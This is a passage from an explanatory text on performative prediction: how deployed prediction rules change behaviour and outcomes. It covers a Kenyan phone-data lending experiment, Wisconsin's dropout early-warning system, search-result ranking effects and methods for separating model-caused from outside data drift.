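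Björkegren and colleagues revised the paper as *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), and an online appendix from August 2026 lists the cost of every behaviour they tested. The last column here shows the response that each cost implies.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost | Weekly change if each unit pays 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| texts sent | 0.035 | +29 |
| texts received | 0.037 | +27 |
| calls made | 0.48 | +2.1 |
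| calls received | 1.11 | +0.9 |
| different people called in working hours | 1.70 | +0.6 |
| different people who call in working hours | 6.67 | +0.15 |
| average length of a call, in seconds | 3.1 million | almost none |

Texts moved much more than calls. Outgoing calls moved more than incoming ones, as one would expect, since an incoming call requires someone else to act. Outgoing and incoming texts moved by almost the same amount, perhaps because people who send more texts get more replies.

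Simple counts also moved more than complex measures. The cost of making the number of texts sent vary more from one weekday to the next was 28, about 800 times the cost of sending a text. This comparison is loose because a unit of variation is not equivalent to a single text. The estimation method pushes costs towards infinity unless the data show a response, so costs in the millions are not real measurements and probably mean that the researchers detected no response.

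The individual estimates are imprecise. The figure of 24.5 texts has a standard error of 16.1. The 2020 version reported p-values below 0.01 for three of the five behaviours in its main table. The 2025 version accounts for the similarity between the same person's weeks, and none of the five is then individually significant at the 5 per cent level. A joint test still rejects the hypothesis that payments had no effect on any of the behaviours (p < 0.001). The experiment therefore shows that people respond to payments, but the cost of any single behaviour remains uncertain.

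The experiment found little evidence that paying for one behaviour changes another. Only about 5 per cent of these cross-effects were significant at the 5 per cent level, as would be expected by chance, and Björkegren and colleagues set them all to zero in their final cost matrix. People did send more texts when the app rewarded missed incoming calls, presumably to ask their contacts to call. If that effect is real, it would be an arrow between two features, like those in the recourse models for job applicants.

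### How the estimator uses the costs

An ordinary regression chooses the intercept α and the weights w that best predict an outcome y from natural behaviour x. The strategy-robust estimator, as Björkegren and colleagues call it, instead predicts y from the behaviour that the rule itself will bring about:

$$\min_{\alpha,\,w}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y-\alpha-w^{\top}(x+C_i^{-1}w)\big)^2\Big]$$

The weights appear twice because they both score the behaviour and change it. If changing behaviour is infinitely costly, the second term inside the brackets vanishes and the method becomes ordinary regression.

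The cost matrix C_i has a subscript because some people find it easier to change their behaviour than others, and this variation causes most of the loss in predictive accuracy. If everyone made 20 extra calls, the policymaker could subtract 20 from each total and predict as well as before. Suppose instead that x is the number of calls, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and that y equals x exactly. Half of the population can't change x, and the other half raise it by 2 for every unit of weight the model puts on it.

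| Rule | Weight | Intercept | Mean squared error after people respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary regression | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| same weight, corrected for the average response | 1 | −1 | 1.00 |
| strategy-robust | 0.59 | −0.35 | 0.29 |

The robust rule puts less weight on x, which makes it less accurate for natural behaviour but reduces the gap between people who can change x and people who can't. In the Kenyan data, people at the 90th percentile of ability to change their behaviour found it twice as easy as people at the 10th. Participants who said they had advanced technical skills found it only 9 per cent easier than the rest, so most of this variation was unobserved.

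The two methods produced different rules for predicting income. The standard rule, a regression that limits the number of features, paid 0.625 shillings for each call made, deducted 0.395 for each text sent, and paid a little for texts received. The robust rule paid 0.542 shillings for each call and deducted 0.107 for each text sent. It replaced texts received with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to change.

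### The loss from disclosing the rule

In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for instance, high-income earners. The researchers randomised whether people faced a standard or a robust rule, and whether they were told only the target or shown the full formula and a calculator for trying out different behaviours. The table gives the typical difference (root mean squared error) between what the app paid and what it should have paid, averaged over all the characteristics tested.

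| | Rule hidden | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23 per cent (standard error 5.9 percentage points). For the robust rule, the 2020 version reports a loss of about 8 per cent and the 2025 version reports 9.3 per cent (standard error 4.2 points). That figure compares the disclosed robust rule with the hidden standard rule, which is the right comparison for a lender deciding whether to replace a hidden rule with a disclosed one. Compared with its own hidden version, the disclosed robust rule had a loss of 11 per cent.

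Among disclosed rules, the robust ones had 11 per cent lower error than the standard ones (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.495). Phone use explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in income, so even before anyone responded to the rules, paying everyone the same amount would have been almost as accurate.

People changed their behaviour in the direction a rule rewarded mainly when they could see the rule. Across all disclosed rules, 75 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction, compared with 39 per cent when the rule was hidden. This supports the idea, from the job applicant example, that a deployed model affects features through what people believe about the model.

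The fitted model predicted errors much better for robust rules than for standard ones. It predicted that disclosure would raise the standard rules' error to $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. People may respond less to a formula with several terms than to a payment for one behaviour. The model ranked the rules correctly, but a lender that uses measured costs to forecast the damage from gaming could overestimate it.

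The response sizes may not carry over to real loans either. At enrolment, the researchers discussed with participants how to change different behaviours, which probably increased the response. Someone with more at stake, however, could respond much more strongly. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 news report about a fraudster who spent several months using 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's approval rule, then took $30,000 in one day.

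A lender that can't run such an experiment could ask people how they would respond. Björkegren and colleagues put hypothetical questions to 171 people, including researchers and online workers, and the costs implied by their answers correlated at 0.30 with the measured ones. In simulations, a rule for income built on these answers achieved about four fifths of the improvement gained from using the measured costs, but a rule for intelligence achieved none. Repeated retraining was less dependable. In their simulations, it came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse.

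### The arrow that the Kenyan experiment leaves out

The researchers recorded income and most other target characteristics once, in a survey at enrolment, and treated them as fixed. Y therefore isn't downstream of h, as in the original model of strategic classification. The model in the 2020 paper explicitly excludes behaviours that cause the outcome, such as studying for a test. The experiment therefore measures the effect of h on X but not any effect of X on Y, and every response counts as gaming by assumption.

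This is reasonable for phone calls, since a week of extra calls is unlikely to raise anyone's income. It would be a poor assumption for paying down debt. However, the same design could measure both arrows. Random payments for reducing debt would be an instrument for debt, like the random admission rules in the university case, if the lender also recorded later repayment and the payments affected repayment only through debt. (That condition could fail, because the payment itself gives borrowers more money.)

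### Whether a "high risk" label changes graduation

Like a clinical risk score, a school's early-warning score can change the outcome without students changing their features, because staff may give extra help to students it flags. The graph is h → label → help → graduation. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) estimated the combined effect of the last two arrows for Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System. The system ran from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). It used more than 40 features to estimate each middle-school student's probability of graduating from high school on time, then sorted students into low, moderate and high risk.

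The labels weren't assigned at random, so the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, comparing students just above a cut-off with students just below it. A hospital could do the same with patients near an alarm's threshold.

The estimated effect of a higher-risk label was a 5 per cent increase in on-time graduation, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2 to 12. The label may have helped, but the data are also consistent with no effect. The interval implies a standard error of about 3.6 points, so a study of the same design would need roughly four times as many students to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points. This study already used state-wide records of more than 200,000 students from 2013 to 2021.

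The estimate also applies only to students near a cut-off. It would overstate the total benefit if a counsellor with limited time helped students just inside the high-risk group instead of those just outside it. The graduation rate would then jump at the cut-off even if the state's overall rate stayed the same.

The predictions sorted students well. About 97 per cent of students in the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 70 per cent in the high-risk group. A self-fulfilling prophecy probably doesn't explain this 27-point gap, because even at the bottom of the confidence interval, the label lowers the graduation rate by only 2 points. The effect could be different for students far from the cut-off.

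The effect may have been small because schools lacked the guidance and resources to turn a label into useful help. About two thirds of schools regularly logged on to the system, and the state recommended but didn't require that they attend to high-risk students first. But the estimate was still uncertain when Perdomo and colleagues looked only at schools that actively used the system.

Perdomo and colleagues argue that choosing which students to help by school and district would do at least as much good as using individual scores. Within the same school environment, characteristics such as test scores, race and gender are only weakly related to graduation, and five schools account for 10 per cent of the state's dropouts. The argument assumes that help works equally well for every student who isn't already very likely to graduate. If some students benefit much more than others, and individual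 features reveal which ones, individual scores could still be useful.

Earlier trials randomised the deployment itself. Perdomo and colleagues describe a 2014 trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, in which roughly half the schools adopted an early-warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence, but the system had no effect on suspensions or on the share of students with low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. These trials measure the effect of having a system at all, which the comparison at the cut-off can't do, but they were too short to measure graduation.

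### Moving a search result down the page

Clicks respond within seconds, so researchers can measure an effect on them far more precisely. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, studied how the order of search results affects what people click. Their graph has three variables. A person's query affects both the arrangement of results and the click, and the arrangement affects the click:

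$$\text{query}\to\text{arrangement}\to\text{click},\qquad \text{query}\to\text{click}$$

Ordinary search logs don't isolate the effect of arrangement on clicks, because a search engine puts the results people are likely to want at the top. The researchers wrote a browser extension that rearranged the page before the user saw it. For each search, it chose at random between the original order and several alternatives, such as swapping the first and second results. This breaks the link between query and arrangement without requiring the search company's cooperation. More than 80 people used the extension for five months and made about 57,000 searches.

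The effect of an alternative arrangement a′ on the result that was originally first is

$$\delta(a')=P(\text{click on that result}\mid a')-P(\text{click on that result}\mid a_0)$$

where a₀ is the original arrangement. If people clicked only according to fixed preferences, δ would be zero. On Google, moving the first result down one place reduced its clicks by 42 per cent, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than 50 per cent. If a result would have received 50 clicks in first place, it would get about 29 in second. The reduction reached 66 per cent when the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes. Bing showed an even larger effect of position, but with wider confidence intervals because participants used it less.

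The estimates come from many searches but few people, so they may not represent search users. They also measure only the immediate response. People click on the top result partly because they trust the search engine's order, and they might lose some of that trust if a company permanently put worse results first.

An earlier paper, *Performative Power* (2022), drew on an observational study of search advertising in which an advertisement in the top slot got about 21 per cent more clicks than it would have in the second. For ordinary results, the 42 per cent fall in clicks from first to second place is equivalent to a 72 per cent rise from second to first, which is more than three times the effect for advertisements.

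The European Commission's case against Google, which was fined €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service, prompted the 2024 experiment. To estimate Google's influence in that case, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner multiply the 66 per cent click effect by the shares of traffic it concerns. The result is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30 per cent, which they regard as a conservative lower bound. As the calculation shows, a strong arrow produces a large effect on the whole population only if the decision also reaches many people.

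### Separating the model's effect from outside change

An organisation that has deployed a model often sees that its data have changed but not why. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *performative drift*, which the model's predictions cause, from *intrinsic drift*, which has other causes. Standard drift detectors flag both kinds but can't distinguish them.

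Their method, CheckerBoard, replaces the model's predictions with an artificial pattern for some of the incoming cases:

1. Divide the range of a feature into bands, and give every case in a band the same prediction, alternating between neighbouring bands.
2. After a fixed number of cases, such as 1,000, swap the predictions.
3. For each such period, measure how the density of cases in each class changed between the beginning and the end.
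4. Test whether these changes differ between cases that received a correct prediction and cases that received a wrong one.

Suppose a lender alternates between periods of approving and rejecting applicants in some income band. If approvals attract similar applicants, applications from that band will rise during approval periods but not during rejection periods. A recession that reduces applications throughout would affect both kinds of period, so it should not produce this pattern. This method tests whether predictions affect which cases arrive later, whereas the 2026 test by Gower-Winter and Krempl, from the clinical case, checks whether predictions affect the outcomes of the people who receive them.

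In simulated data streams of 100,000 cases, CheckerBoard detected drift more often when the periods were longer, because feedback had more time to build up, and less often when the ordinary model supplied predictions for a larger share of cases. In some settings, it raised false alarms in up to 20 per cent of runs without performative drift, whereas a well-calibrated test at the same 1 per cent significance level would do so in about 1 per cent. Gower-Winter and colleagues still consider this result promising.

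The method also needs people to respond quickly and an organisation that can tolerate deliberately arbitrary decisions. It might suit a spam filter, but it wouldn't suit Wisconsin's schools, where graduation comes years after the label and a wrong label could deprive a student of help.

Once both kinds of drift are present, they affect retraining in different ways. *Partially Performative Prediction* writes its blend of the two at time t as

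$$D_t(h)=(1-\lambda_t)\,D(h)+\lambda_t P_t$$

Here P_t is the part that the model doesn't affect and λ_t is its share. At any moment there is a performatively stable model, which retraining would leave unchanged. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to this model by at most (1 − λ_t)r, where r is larger when people respond more strongly to changes in the model.

If r is 1.25 and the model causes all of the shift, the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining converges. If 40 per cent of the data is unaffected by the model, the factor falls to 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75, and the distance to the stable model shrinks by at least a quarter each round. But outside change also moves the stable model. If it moves by one unit every round, the retrained model can stay up to 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 units behind it. Having a large share of data that the model doesn't affect therefore helps retraining when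 the outside world is steady, but can hurt it when the outside world changes quickly.

The formula doesn't say how to find λ_t from data, and a before-and-after comparison can't determine it. But the formula does show how to isolate the model's effect. If an organisation uses two models on randomly chosen groups in the same period, the outside part cancels:

$$D_t(h_2)-D_t(h_1)=(1-\lambda_t)\big(D(h_2)-D(h_1)\big)$$

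Suppose 30 per cent of a lender's applicants had low debt last year under model h₁. This year the lender tells a random half of potential applicants that it will use h₁ and the other half that it will use h₂. The shares with low debt are 36 per cent in the first group and 42 per cent in the second. Of the 12-point rise in the second group, 6 points are due to switching models and 6 to outside change. This comparison works only if people in one group don't react to the other group's model, which is hard to ensure when applicants talk to each other. In the Kenya experiment, once participants had seen a disclosed rule for a characteristic, the researchers never gave them a hidden rule for the same characteristic.

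The cancellation also depends on outside events not changing how people respond. Björkegren and colleagues point out that the cost of changing phone behaviour depends partly on market prices. If a phone company made texts free, people would send more of them under any model and could more easily game a model that rewards texting. The lender would then have to measure the response again.
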